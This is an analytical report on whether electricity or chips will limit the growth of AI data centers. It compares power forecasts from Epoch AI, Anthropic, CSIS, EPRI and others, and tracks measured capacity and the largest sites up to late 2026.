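EPRI and Epoch projected that the power capacity of all AI data centers in the United States would exceed 50 GW by 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025. The projection depends heavily on how fast spending grows. They estimated that the $371 billion the largest cloud companies were expected to invest in 2025 could buy about 10 GW of new capacity. If that spending grew by 40% a year, the US total would reach about 50 GW. If it grew by 5% a year, as Bloomberg Intelligence expected, the total would reach only 30 GW, even without a power shortage.

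The International Energy Agency projected that data centers worldwide would use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, with use by AI-focused sites tripling. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports this projection and the agency's expectation that high-bandwidth memory, a chip component, would stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

### Anthropic's deadline of 2028

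In July 2025 the AI company Anthropic estimated, partly by comparing other forecasts, that US AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028. SemiAnalysis had projected in 2024 that US AI would need 56 GW of IT capacity by 2028, and half of RAND's worldwide total is about 58 GW. RAND took its growth rate for chips from Epoch, so these forecasts are not fully independent.

Anthropic also calculated from its own plans. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. If four or five US companies did the same, training would require 20–25 GW, and running the finished models would probably require at least as much again, for a total of 40–50 GW or more. A month later, EPRI and Epoch projected only 1–2 GW for the largest training run in 2028. They extrapolated from already released models, while Anthropic knew what it hoped to build. Anthropic's higher figure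 may reflect newer information, or it may just be too ambitious.

Anthropic forecast demand and also said that the United States was not on track to meet it. It expected that infrastructure constraints "may start significantly limiting" domestic AI operations by 2028. It reasoned that a gigawatt-scale data center could take two years to build, so a developer that wanted to open one in 2028 needed most of its permits by 2026. But environmental reviews, local zoning, transmission lines and grid connections could each take years.

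This is a good argument that some projects would be late, but it does not show how large the shortage would be, because Anthropic never estimated how many gigawatts would be ready. As Anthropic noted, developers could also open sites before every approval arrived, either at partial capacity or by generating some of their own power.

Epoch's 2024 calculation seems too low to substitute for the missing estimate. Its 47% annual growth would have given US AI about 14 GW in 2028, compared with Anthropic's 50 GW. By mid-2026, the AI data centers that Epoch tracked, not all of them in the United States, already had 20.4 GW.

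Anthropic was asking the government for faster permits, federal land and help with grid connections, so it had a reason to describe the problem as urgent. It also said the government could solve the problem in time. If the United States reaches 50 GW in 2028, Anthropic can say that officials acted, which makes its warning hard to refute.

### A calculation from tokens

Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, reached the opposite ranking for 2024. They estimated that AI in the United States used 65 TWh that year and that producing a token, one of the pieces of words that language models read and write, takes 0.0005 watt-hours. At that rate, the electricity could have produced 44,500 tokens a day for every person on Earth, but they estimated actual output at about 125. They concluded from the gap that hardware deployment, not energy, was the binding constraint. Chicago Booth,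 the business school where Polson teaches, summarized the result as a shortage of chips and data centers.

Hardware may well have been the constraint in 2024, but this calculation doesn't establish it. The 65 TWh is an estimate of the electricity that AI hardware consumed, so that hardware must already have been running. A gap of more than 350-fold suggests that the estimate of tokens is too low, that each token takes more energy than Litowitz and colleagues assumed, or that much of the electricity went to something else. They say that training takes 30–40% of AI's electricity, but this explains very little of such a large gap.

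In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz and colleagues took the upper end of a projection for 2028, 326 TWh, and found that it would be enough for 225,000 tokens per person per day. They assume that this electricity will be available, and they leave open whether the world will have enough energy, copper and chip factories. AI World's *From the chip to the grid* (2026) presents their result as the point at which the constraint moves from chips to power, but the paper contains no such forecast. The 326 TWh is close to Anthropic's estimate, since 50 GW running at about 75% of capacity would use 329 TWh in a year.

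### The forecasts side by side

The published figures often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. Some cover the whole world and others only the United States, and some include data centers not used for AI.

| Forecast | Method | Figure | Year | Demand or shortage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Growth of the largest clusters | 10 GW, then 100 GW, for one cluster | 2028 and 2030 | Demand, with an argument that gas could meet it |
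| Epoch AI, August 2024 | Training trend, set against utility and analyst forecasts | 6 GW needed for one run, 8 GW available (range 2–45) | 2030 | Both demand and supply, with no shortage on the central estimates |
| Gartner, November 2024 | Electricity needed by new AI servers | Power restricts 40% of AI data centers | 2027 | Shortage, with no published supply estimate |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, December 2024 | Chip shipments | 74–132 GW for all US data centers | 2028 | Demand |
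| RAND, January 2025 | Growth of chip production | 117 GW for AI worldwide | 2028 | Demand |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Other forecasts and its own plans | At least 50 GW for US AI | 2028 | Demand, with a warning based on permit times |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, August 2025 | Computation, efficiency and length of runs | 4–16 GW for the largest run, over 50 GW for US AI | 2030 | Demand |
| Litowitz and colleagues, March 2026 | Energy per token | 326 TWh for US AI | 2028 | Demand, which they assume the grid meets |
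| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | Current trend | 100 GW for US AI | 2030 | Demand, which supply "probably" meets |

### Whether the deadlines moved

Musk moved his prediction from 2025 to 2026 after the first date passed. The forecasters who published calculations had mostly chosen 2027, 2028 or 2030, and none of those dates had arrived by December 2026. They kept their dates but revised the quantities, nearly always upward.

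Epoch AI's forecasts changed the most. In a 2024 report, it expected US data centers to have about 30 GW for AI in 2030. A year later, in a study with EPRI, it projected more than 50 GW. In July 2026 Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch, said demand from US AI data centers could reach 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continued. For comparison, all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

The three numbers are not strictly comparable, because the 30 GW was an estimate of supply and the other two describe demand. But Ostrovsky also judged that US generation would probably keep up, partly because electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs. In 2024, by contrast, Epoch expected all US data centers together to have only 90 GW. If other uses took 60 GW, supplying AI with 100 GW would require total data center capacity to grow by about 26% a year from 2024, near the top of the range that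 Epoch then thought achievable. Ostrovsky did not redo the supply calculation, so the new outlook is based on less calculation than the 2024 one.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence for governments, also raised its power estimate for the largest training runs of 2030, from 1–5 GW in the January 2025 edition to 4–16 GW in the 2026 edition, but kept the same conclusion about energy. The earlier range matches the one Epoch had given for the power a single campus could get, although Epoch thought such a run would need 6 GW.

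Forecasts for all US data centers also rose. In the scenarios in EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), data centers use 9–17% of US electricity by 2030, a range 60% higher than in its previous scenarios. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) raised its forecast of installed capacity in 2030 to 118 GW, up 52% from December 2025, which implies an earlier forecast of about 78 GW. Because the forecast is of capacity that companies will install, the increase means BloombergNEF expected them to find far more power than it had predicted seven months earlier.

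BloombergNEF's main reason was that companies had announced another 101 GW of projects. Announcements are weak evidence, and EPRI advises treating announced capacity as an indicator of the project pipeline, not a forecast of peak demand. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton doubts the most extreme forecasts because the economic incentive to improve efficiency has tended to keep actual use below them.

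A forecast from June 2026 still showed a shortage. According to *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026), Morgan Stanley estimated that the chips Nvidia had scheduled would require 67.6 GW of new US data-center capacity by 2028. Construction under way and spare grid capacity would provide about 30 GW. Gas turbines, fuel cells and converted bitcoin mines would reduce the shortfall to about 11 GW. Waggs is a pseudonymous newsletter writer, so the figures need caution, but the method at least compares supply with demand.

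It also assumes that Nvidia can deliver all its chips on schedule. If a lack of memory or wafers delayed a sixth of them, the remaining 11 GW shortage would disappear without any additional power plants.

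## The economic case that power would not bind

In 2024 Epoch AI could not tell how much extra spending would speed up the supply of power, so it left that possibility out of its calculation. Sixteen months later, Epoch's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) made spending the center of its argument. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so buyers can pay far more than the normal rate for it. At those prices they can use sources that are faster to build but that a utility would reject as too expensive. Epoch expected power shortages to add months, but not years, to construction times.

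The essay was a reply to people who thought China would win the AI race because it builds power plants faster. These people took the nearly flat US electricity supply of recent decades as proof that the country could no longer build. Epoch AI pointed out that the price of electricity, after inflation, had also been roughly flat for twenty years. If Americans had wanted much more power than the country could supply, the price should have risen. This is a good reason to think that they hadn't, though it doesn't show how fast the country can build now that they want more.

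### Electricity's share of the cost

A data center that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 TWh. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the bill is about $530 million. That rate is slightly above the industrial rates that Newkirk and colleagues report for East Texas and Georgia.

The buildings and equipment cost much more. Epoch AI used a figure of $30 billion per gigawatt, while the costs in its *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025) come to about $24 billion. The table spreads these sums over five years and adds a $50 billion case with much more expensive hardware.

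| Buildings and equipment for 1 GW | Cost per year over five years | Electricity per year | Rise in total cost if the power price doubles | If it triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 billion | $4.8 billion | $0.53 billion | 10% | 20% |
| $30 billion | $6 billion | $0.53 billion | 8% | 16% |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $0.53 billion | 5% | 10% |

Buildings last longer than five years, so the yearly capital cost is somewhat too high. But data centers rarely run at full power all year, so the electricity bill is too high as well.

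A gigawatt's worth of servers and networking equipment loses $4 billion in value during a year in storage. Paying double for power would cost an extra $2.6 billion over five years, which is less than that loss. Paying triple would cost an extra $5.3 billion, which is more, but a company that stored its hardware for a year would also miss that year's income from computing.

### What a year of computing is worth

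In their paper on speed to power, Newkirk and colleagues valued an hour of an H100's time at $2.40, the price on a rental index. In that hour the chip uses about 1 kWh, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. A company with a grid connection in Georgia would spend about 6 cents on electricity to produce computing it could rent out for $2.40.

In their model, a data center with 100,000 of these chips needs 131 MW, and a year's delay loses it $2.1 billion in rent. That is $16 billion per gigawatt, or about $12 billion at the 1,700 W per chip that Epoch had used. Both figures overstate the loss for a company that has not yet bought its chips, because it can keep its money while it waits. Subtracting $6.5 billion a year for capital and electricity leaves a loss of roughly $6–9.5 billion, which is still more than ten times the yearly cost of paying double for power.

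Newkirk and colleagues then compared four ways of powering a training site at 4,317 locations, using this formula:

speed-adjusted cost per kWh = (capital + running costs + computing lost while waiting) ÷ electricity delivered

The numerator and denominator are both totals over the life of the project, with later years discounted at 7% a year. Each system had to supply the site's full load in at least 99% of hours.

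Two of the options were off-grid solar panels with batteries, one using alternating current, like the grid, and the other using direct current throughout. The direct-current version cost 9 cents less per kWh on average, because panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, so the site needs fewer conversions. The table shows how often each of the remaining options was cheapest.

| Option | Time to power | Cheapest in | Cheapest if gas takes three years |
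|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-current solar and batteries | 2 years | 85% of locations | 55% |
| Off-grid gas with diesel backup | About 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 2.5–5 years | 15% | 9% |

In the oil country of West Texas, power from the direct-current solar system costs 27 cents per kWh, compared with 6 cents from the grid. A site with 100,000 chips would pay about $190 million more each year for solar. Over 25 years, discounted at 7%, the extra cost is about $2.2 billion, or roughly the value of the computing lost in a one-year delay. Solar is therefore worth the extra cost if it arrives more than about a year before the grid connection. It is clearly the better choice when the grid wait is five years, but the choice is close when the wait is three. This is consistent with the paper's result for East Texas and Georgia, where waits are about three years and the grid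 is cheapest.

The ranking is sensitive to the price of computing. If an H100-hour were worth $1.61 rather than $2.40, the grid would be cheaper than direct-current solar in about half the locations.

The model's result for solar is even more sensitive to how long gas plants take to build. Newkirk and colleagues assumed that turbines would take three years to arrive and construction about another year. But Epoch AI reported that smaller gas turbines derived from jet engines can go from order to operation in 18–24 months, though they may cost over 50% more than large, efficient plants. If developers can get gas that quickly, it would probably replace solar at many of the locations where the model selects solar.

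The 85% also counts every location equally, whether or not companies want to build there. The cost of solar depends on the longest cloudy spell the batteries must cover. It was 21 cents at a site in Colorado and 61 cents at one on the foggy coast of northern California, though the two get nearly the same yearly sunlight. The system takes up hundreds or thousands of acres, and some of the protective equipment for direct current is not yet on the market. In December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar. The paper argues convincingly that early power is worth a lot, but less convincingly that developers will get it from solar.

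### Where 100 GW could come from

Buyers' willingness to pay for power matters only if suppliers can add enough capacity. Epoch AI assumed that US data centers for AI would need 100 GW by 2030, about a tenth of the country's peak capacity. Adding that much over four or five years would require capacity to grow by 2–3% a year, which last happened in about the 1980s.

Gas was the largest conventional power source in Epoch AI's analysis. GE Vernova planned to build 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, and Siemens planned 22 GW rising to more than 30 GW. Together they would build more than 200 GW by 2030 for customers worldwide. The United States provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If American buyers took the same shares of the turbines, they would get roughly 70 GW between 2026 and 2030. Grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity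 at peak times, which leaves less than 60 GW for all US customers. Mitsubishi and smaller manufacturers would add to this, and Epoch AI suggested that AI companies willing to spend enough could buy many of the turbines others had ordered.

For solar, Epoch AI assumed that the United States would keep installing 40 GW a year, its 2024 rate. Five years of this would add 200 GW, which Epoch divided by five to get 40 GW of usable supply for data centers. Much of that reduction accounts for hours without sun. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* notes that annual peak solar output in Texas rose from 4 GW in 2020 to 29.8 GW in 2025, while the price of power at 1 p.m. fell from 93% to 39% of the price in the most expensive hour. Without batteries, more panels mostly add power when there is already plenty.

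On these figures, solar and gas from the two big manufacturers add up to just under 100 GW, and AI would have to take all of it. Epoch's confidence that supply would suffice therefore depends a good deal on the remaining large source, which requires no new power plants.

### Flexible load

A grid must be able to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of its equipment is idle on ordinary days. A data center that agrees to cut its use when demand peaks can run on this spare capacity the rest of the year.

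Suppose a region has prepared for a peak of 100 GW, and a new group of data centers wants a constant 10 GW. Whenever other customers use less than 90 GW, the data centers can run at full power. If other demand reaches 94 GW on a hot afternoon, they must cut their use from 10 GW to 6 GW for that hour. The curtailment rate is the total electricity lost to such cuts, divided by the electricity the data centers would have used at full power.

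In *Rethinking Load Growth*, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) calculated how much new load 22 grid areas, which together serve 95% of US peak demand, could take. They increased the new load in each area until the required curtailment reached a chosen limit. The areas could take 76 GW at a curtailment rate of 0.25%, 98 GW at 0.5%, and 126 GW at 1%.

A rate of 0.25% equals a complete shutdown for 22 hours a year. Most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours, in events averaging 1.7 hours. In nearly 90% of those hours, the new users could keep at least half their power. Losing 0.25% of a year's computing would cost $30–40 million per gigawatt at the H100 rental price, compared with $12–16 billion for a year's delay. A data center could avoid losing any computing by switching to batteries or generators.

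Norris and colleagues tested whether existing power plants could serve the new load, but not whether transmission lines could carry the electricity to it. They also ignored limits on how quickly plants can start and change output. They warned against concluding that the country could meet its needs without new plants or a larger grid. The spare capacity is also tied to particular regions. At a 0.5% curtailment rate, PJM, the grid that includes Northern Virginia, could take 18 GW and Texas 10 GW, but a developer in Texas can't use PJM's share. Epoch AI was itself uneasy about relying on an untested method for close to 100 GW.

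Data centers have not widely adopted flexibility despite its apparently low cost, and Ostrovsky conceded in July 2026 that they would already be doing it if it were easy. One reason is that a developer may get nothing in return. *Power Access for AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, notes that markets can pay power plants to produce less when there is too much electricity, but no comparable framework rewards large users for cutting demand when there is too little. Site upgrades are planned as if everything draws power at once, so a developer who promises to cut back at peak times may still have to wait for equipment sized for a level of demand it will never reach.

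The rules are also disputed. PJM proposed letting data centers avoid certain charges if they agreed to have their power cut first in emergencies, with compulsory cuts if too few volunteered. According to Epoch AI, data center operators objected that existing customers faced no such obligation, and utilities argued that PJM had no authority to create such a service. Some computing, such as answering a waiting user, is hard to interrupt. But large training runs already stop and restart when chips fail, so they should be able to handle a planned cut of an hour or two. By the end of 2025, Google had agreed to flexible arrangements in Indiana and Tennessee, and several companies were testing the software.

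### Splitting one training run among several sites

Spare power around the country does not directly help a developer who wants 10 GW in one place. In October 2025, Epoch AI examined whether a training run of that size could instead be split across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near an existing gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites.

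Each site would hold a copy of the model and use part of each batch of training data to calculate how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. The sites would then combine their results, update all the copies and begin the next batch. The advantage of this method, called data parallelism, is that the sites have to exchange results only once per batch.

Epoch AI considered a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. This requires about 1.8 million updates, so a 100-day run has 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch wanted exchanging each update across the network to take no more than 5% of that time, or about a quarter of a second. Light needs 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the data takes about 0.19 seconds if each link carries 6 petabits (6 million billion bits) a second. The total is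 about 0.22 seconds, so the run would be at most five days longer even if the chips sat idle during every exchange.

The fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 0.2% of the roughly $240 billion for the data centers and servers.

The result depends on the size of the batches, which Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller experiments. The largest batches used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the 100-day run would have only 0.27 seconds for each update, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would nearly double the length of the run unless the chips could keep working during the exchange. More fiber would shorten the exchange, but it cannot reduce the time light takes to travel.

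Companies have used the method on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested split training on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes Microsoft and Google as building connected gigawatt-scale data centers. Still, Epoch AI expected developers to prefer a single campus as long as they could find the power. A split run has more points of failure and needs permits in several states, and future training methods may require more communication than long-distance links can handle.

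Splitting a training run across sites still requires connecting each one to the grid. Epoch AI reports that grid requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months, and all 23 of its sites would be larger than that. The sites' spare capacity also cannot simply be added to the 76 GW from flexible load, because Norris and colleagues largely counted it already. The plant with the most to spare, in Maryland, generates only 2% of its potential annual output because the grid needs it only at peaks. A data center that relied on it would have to cut its use at those times, as a flexible load would.

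### The Safety Report and CSIS

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts much of the optimistic case. It judges that energy will probably not stop the growth of computing before 2030, because US efforts to build power infrastructure and connect data centers across regions will probably be enough to support training runs of around 10 GW. But 10 GW is only the middle of the report's 4–16 GW range for the largest runs in 2030. The report also lists the growth of energy production among the constraints on which evidence is limited.

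By contrast, CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, written in early 2025 with funding from OpenAI, called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on expanding US computing. Data centers in Northern Virginia faced waits of up to seven years, and a developer who ordered gas turbines at the time was unlikely to have a working plant before 2030.

CSIS also argued that the country had effectively no spare capacity. Total generating capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of this was wind and solar, which replaced coal plants. When the grid operator PJM plans for peak demand, it counts on 84% of a coal plant's capacity, 34% of a wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. By that measure, national capacity had stagnated or even fallen, so each new gigawatt of data centers would need a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

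The CSIS analysis and the 76 GW that Norris and colleagues found need not conflict, because they concern different hours. A grid can have no spare capacity on the hottest afternoon and tens of gigawatts on an ordinary night. CSIS is right about data centers that need full power at all times, but Norris and colleagues may be right about those that can sometimes use less.

The evidence that power was scarcer than chips is weaker. CSIS said that the largest cloud companies could not power all the chips they already had, but it did not say how many were idle. Its main evidence was that developers cared more about getting power quickly than about its price. That shows that getting power early was valuable, which Epoch would also accept.

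The two sides differ mostly over how long the delays would last. If AI computing doubled every year and power shortages delayed every site by six months, the industry would have about 29% less computing at any date than it otherwise would, but the total would still double every year. CSIS and the Safety Report could therefore both be right. If the delays grew longer each year, growth would slow.

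### Delays that money may not shorten

The cost-share argument shows how much buyers could pay for power, but not how much more power they would get by paying it. One AI company can get power sooner by outbidding a utility for a turbine. If every AI company does this, the price rises until some of them drop out, and the number of turbines stays the same until manufacturers expand production.

Supply can be slow to respond to higher prices, as it has been for electrical equipment. Norris and colleagues cite a federal advisory council's finding that the wait for transformers grew from less than a year in 2020 to between two and five years in 2024, while costs rose by 80%. One federal power agency reported that waits for high-voltage circuit breakers had grown to as long as five and a half years, after prices had risen 140% in two years.

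Permits and pipelines are harder to speed up with money. CSIS describes how state permitting held up transmission lines that PJM had approved to bring more power to Northern Virginia. Generating power on site avoids the wait for transmission, but a large gas plant needs a large pipeline. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid generation.

Epoch AI replied that developers could often get around the slowest step. They could buy smaller turbines, build where the grid had spare capacity, or combine their own solar power with flexible demand. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. But one company's success with 140 MW does not show that the whole industry could do the same for 100 GW, because the first developers take the spare turbines and the best sites.

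The calculations also omit some costs and competing demands. Newkirk and colleagues left out the substations and lines that a new grid customer may require, so their estimate of grid costs is too low. They also assumed that developers could acquire land without delay, which favors solar. They estimated grid waits from the records of power plants seeking a connection, because they had no comparable data for large users.

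Epoch AI added up how much power each source might provide but did not subtract the new capacity needed to replace old plants. According to CSIS, utilities prioritize replacing old plants over supplying new customers, and about 130 GW of US coal capacity was at least 40 years old. CSIS expected many of those coal plants to stay open through the 2020s, which would leave more new generation for data centers at first and less in the 2030s.

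The high value of early power also depends on having chips to run. A company that is still waiting for its chips, or that can install them at another site, does not lose $12–16 billion when a gigawatt of power arrives a year late.

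## Measured growth of data-center capacity

Nobody publishes a complete count of the world's AI data centers. Analysts estimate their capacity from the chips that manufacturers sell or from the sites they can find in satellite images and permits, while energy agencies model how much electricity the sites use. The totals differ considerably, but they suggest more AI capacity by late 2026 than Epoch AI's 2024 calculation allowed for.

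### Counting chips and counting sites

Epoch AI estimates the power AI chips need by multiplying the number sold by each chip's rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and losses. By this method, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, close to the peak demand of New York State. The count covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and extrapolates part of the last quarter from earlier growth.

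Epoch took the multiplier of 2.5 from a data center that uses Nvidia's GB200 systems, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes total power as roughly twice the chips' rating. Using 2 would lower the total to 24 GW. The chip counts are also estimates, and the upper end of most of their 90% intervals is about twice the lower end.

Epoch's power total stops at the end of 2025, but its other figures allow rough updates. In July 2026 the New York Times, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, reported Epoch's estimate that data centers held about 20 million AI chips. If those chips averaged 700 W, the rating of an H100, they would need 14 GW at full load.

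Epoch's list of sites implies a later world total of about 44 GW in late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September 2026, and the list later grew to 99, with the 20.4 GW of facility power mentioned earlier. The estimate assumes that these 99 sites hold 46% of the world's AI computing and a similar share of its power. Epoch's range for the computing share, 30–79%, gives a total of 26 to 68 GW. The true total may be above 44 GW because the list favors new sites, whose chips do more computing per watt.

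Epoch AI often infers a site's IT capacity from the cooling equipment visible outside. Where it knows the number and type of chips, it calculates capacity from the chip count and the power each server draws, which is more reliable. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts such estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors at individual sites should partly cancel in the total, unless the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

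### How much of the gap with the 2024 forecast is real

In 2024 Epoch expected AI in the United States to have about 30 GW of power by 2030. The world's AI chips needed that much by the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things, so the table adjusts the newer one step by step.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Adjustment | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold worldwide | None | 30 GW |
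| Chips running worldwide | Three months to install each chip | 25 GW |
| Chips running in the United States | 54–75% of the world total | 14–19 GW |
| The same chips with lower overhead | Rated power × 2 instead of 2.5 | 11–15 GW |
| Average draw, with either overhead | 60–80% of capacity | 7–15 GW |

If sales double capacity every year, as assumed in the second row, the usual three-month delay leaves about 16% of all chips sold not yet running.

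The US share is less certain. According to a summary quoted by Human Progress, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing in its dataset of AI supercomputers, but the dataset covers only a minority of the world's total. Electricity use suggests a lower share. AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh worldwide in 2025 and probably about 2% of US electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Two percent would be about 83 TWh, or 54% of the world total.

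Epoch's 30 GW forecast was for capacity, so the fair comparison is with 11–19 GW, not with the last row. US AI therefore had between a third and two-thirds of its forecast capacity about four years before 2030.

Epoch's forecast implied that US AI capacity would grow by an average of 47% a year. But Epoch calculated AI capacity by subtracting slower-growing uses from the total, so its forecast has AI growing faster than that average at first. The next table shows both steady 47% growth and Epoch's path.

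| End of year | Steady 47% growth | Epoch's subtraction, repeated each year | Estimated US AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 GW | 3 GW | 3 GW |
| 2025 | 6.5 GW | 10 GW | 11–19 GW |
| 2026 | 9.5 GW | 14 GW | 24–33 GW |

The 2026 estimate applies the same US shares to the world total of 44 GW. By this estimate, US AI capacity in late 2026 was roughly what had been forecast for 2030. The lowest combination, a world total of 26 GW and a US share of 54%, gives 14 GW, which leaves no gap with the subtraction path. That combination is unlikely, because most of the 20.4 GW that Epoch has located is in the United States. The five largest sites, all American, together have 4.4 GW of IT capacity, more than Epoch estimated for all US AI at the end of 2023.

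Much of the error seems to come from Epoch setting aside too much of the total for uses other than AI. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that US data centers of all kinds used 76 TWh in 2018 and more than 200 TWh in 2025. That is growth of about 15% a year, the same rate Epoch had assumed for capacity. But AI accounted for about 40% of US data-center electricity in 2025, while Epoch's calculation gave it less than 20% of capacity.

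Epoch still considered a national total well above 30 GW possible, because its range for the largest developer alone went up to 45 GW.

### Whether AI capacity doubles every year

Capacity that grew from 3 GW to 11–19 GW in two years multiplied by 1.9 to 2.5 each year, which can reasonably be summarized as doubling each year. This rate depends on the starting figure, which came from a different method. If US AI data centers had 5 GW at the end of 2023, they would have needed to grow only about 48% a year to reach 11 GW two years later, almost exactly the rate the forecast implied.

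Data series that use one method throughout also show rapid growth, but they cover only leading companies and models. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW a year later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year as of 2025. Smaller operators may have grown more slowly.

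The best reason to doubt that electricity use at AI-focused data centers fully doubled comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that use grew by 17% across all data centers, compared with 3% for world electricity demand, and says only that AI-focused sites grew faster. If total data-center use rose 17% to 485 TWh, it increased by about 70 TWh. Even if AI-focused sites accounted for all of that increase, their use rose from 85 to 155 TWh, or by 83%. If use at other data centers grew by 5%, use at AI-focused sites grew by about 64%.

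The 17% is still compatible with very fast growth in AI, because two-thirds of data-center electricity in 2025 went to sites that were not focused on AI. Electricity use at AI-focused sites could nearly double while the total grew much less.

These totals are estimated rather than metered, and the estimates differ widely. S&P Global puts data-center electricity use in 2025 at 788 TWh, about 60% above the IEA's estimate. Our World in Data attributes up to two-thirds of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which only S&P includes. Much of the rest probably comes from differences in method, since S&P starts from installed capacity and assumes how heavily operators use it. The growth rates are much closer, at about 12% a year from 2020 to 2025 in the IEA's series and 14% in S&P's.

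The 155 TWh estimate is weak evidence about whether chips sat unpowered, even though it is consistent with chip sales. It equals an average draw of 17.7 GW, which is what 22 GW of capacity would use at 80%. If the capacity of all chips sold doubled to 30 GW during 2025, it also averaged about 22 GW over the year, which would leave no room for a large idle stock. But as Mytton explains, the IEA extended a method that starts from equipment shipments and assumes how much the machines run. Such a model could count a server in a warehouse as if it were switched on.

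### The largest single site

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT capacity at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Setting such a record requires a developer to get a lot of power in one place, whereas a national total can grow through many small projects.

| Date | Record holder | IT capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
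| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | SpaceX, Colossus 2 | 946 MW |

SpaceX took over xAI's sites, and Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic. Cooling and losses add about a fifth to IT power at Amazon's sites, so New Carlisle's facility power passed 1 GW first, in March 2026, and its IT capacity reached 1,037 MW by early November. Epoch's most recent figure for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW, about a tenth below the trend's prediction for late November.

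Epoch estimated the growth rate of 2.3 times a year, which gives the ten-month doubling, by fitting only six data points. The 90% interval is 1.9 to 2.7. When Epoch reran the fit 10,000 times with random errors added to each site's date and capacity, most results fell between 1.5 and 2.9. Even the low end of that range, 50% growth a year, is about as fast as the 47% in the 2024 forecast, though that forecast was for the national total, not for an individual site.

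Computing at the largest site has grown faster than power. Epoch AI found that the record for computing at a single site doubles every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Dividing that rate by the growth in power gives about a 1.4-fold annual increase in computing per watt, which agrees with Epoch's separate estimate that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year. Measured in doublings, about a third of the growth in computing therefore came from better chips rather than more power.

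The trend may be about to slow. Epoch expects three sites to set records in 2028, the largest being Microsoft's in Wisconsin at 2,263 MW, but each has about half the capacity that the trend predicts. A line fitted to the projected sites rises by 1.5 times a year. Epoch calls this weak evidence of a slowdown. Its database may also be missing some sites, because it includes a planned site only once construction has started, and the fastest developers go from empty land to an operating site in less than two years. A site that sets a record in late spring 2028 could still have been an empty field in September 2026, though Epoch believes it has found most of the likely record holders.

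### What the companies added

Galileo Research (2026) reports that Microsoft had about 5 GW of data-center capacity in June 2025 and about 6 GW in March 2026, and that it added 1 GW in a single quarter. These figures are rounded, since taken literally they would mean that Microsoft added nothing in the other two quarters.

Microsoft reported in July 2026 that its data-center capacity had doubled in two years. That is growth of 41% a year, well below AI's growth rate. But Microsoft's total includes ordinary cloud computing and office software, so its AI capacity could have grown much faster. Adding a gigawatt every quarter would also be faster than 41% a year, because it would expand a 6 GW fleet by about two-thirds within a year.

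Contracts can make capacity growth look faster than it is. According to Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, Microsoft signed contracts for more than 10 GW in the first seven months of 2026, but most of that capacity will arrive in late 2027 and 2028. They expected SpaceX, which builds unusually quickly, to have about 2 GW at the end of 2026.

### New generation

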